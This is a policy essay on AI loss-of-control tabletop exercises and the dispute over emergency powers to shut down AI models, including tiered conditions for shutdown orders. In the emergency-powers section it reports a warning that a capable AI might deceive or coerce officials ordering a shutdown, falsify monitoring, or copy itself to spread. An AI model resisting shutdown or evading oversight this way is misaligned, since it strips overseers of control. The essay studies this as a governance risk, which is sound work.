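The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises in April and June 2025 about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. In the first, held alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington, participants played US agencies and foreign governments. They received ambiguous intelligence, then signs of foreign interference and of a possible Chinese breakthrough. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) reports that one participant concluded there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it.

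The institute concluded from the two exercises that monitoring and response lag well behind AI capabilities. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add that the exercises revealed a gap in policymakers' understanding of what a loss of control could entail. These results are weaker evidence than RAND's more detailed findings, because the institute designed the exercises partly to test for that gap and reports the results only in general terms.

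More recent exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France showed similar problems among people closer to real decisions. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had 15 to 20 senior officials in each country play cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional government-backed model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. Then an equally capable open-weight model appeared, and the ministers lost most of their leverage over the first developer.

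The officials had no agreed thresholds, so they spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis. They depended on the developer for information about its own model, and they found international negotiations too slow. The government's investment in FlowGPT also made them reluctant to act against it. A country that funds a national AI champion may therefore need to give the shutdown decision to someone other than the minister who funded the company.

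### The dispute over emergency powers

Supporters of powers agreed in advance can point to these delays, and to the risk that a capable system might cause them deliberately. Colgan and colleagues warn that such a system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or falsify the monitoring to hide the problem. If officials then needed two days to obtain a court order, a self-copying agent could spread much further in that time.

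The main objection to a general power to stop AI models is that governments use emergency powers for other purposes. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration used electricity powers designed for wars and sudden crises to keep ageing coal plants open. A government could similarly use a power over AI models to punish a company it disliked or to help a competitor.

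Officials could also make an honest mistake. The Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security, whose secretary suggested in November that AI might be behind a series of ordinary outages. The Act would require him to consult other departments, but apparently not to get their agreement. A mistaken shutdown can do direct harm. CEPA, a policy research centre, argues that the June ban on Anthropic's models hurt the people defending computer systems against attack.

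Opponents of a new law can cite the June order as evidence of how readily a government will disable a product worldwide for reasons it doesn't publish. But the order also supports the case for a law, because it shows that governments without a suitable one will improvise with an unsuitable one. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint that the US has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when to use it. The government would keep that power even if no new law were passed.

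The better choice is probably a narrow power with strict conditions. California's proposal includes several good ones. Officials must use the least restrictive measure that would work, lift the order when the danger has passed, and then investigate what went wrong. The UK's emergency law adds an automatic expiry date and a vote in Parliament. Officials should also publish the grounds for an order, withholding technical details that would help an attacker.

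The conditions for ordering a restriction should become stricter as the disruption it would cause increases. The law might let an official stop one operator's agent at once, with a judge reviewing the order within 48 hours. An order to close a cloud region could require the agreement of a second, independent official and expire after a day unless a court extended it. Separating a national network should need approval from the head of government and a rapid vote in the legislature. These limits are only suggestions, but they would let the least disruptive measures start while people argued about the more disruptive ones.

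Such a law would still leave the practical problem of how to stop a system. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system rather than on how to stop it. A government could test how well its shutdown orders work by asking a datacentre operator to run a harmless program, then having the duty official order it shut down at three in the morning on a Sunday. If the order took six hours to reach somebody who could carry it out, faster court decisions wouldn't help much.
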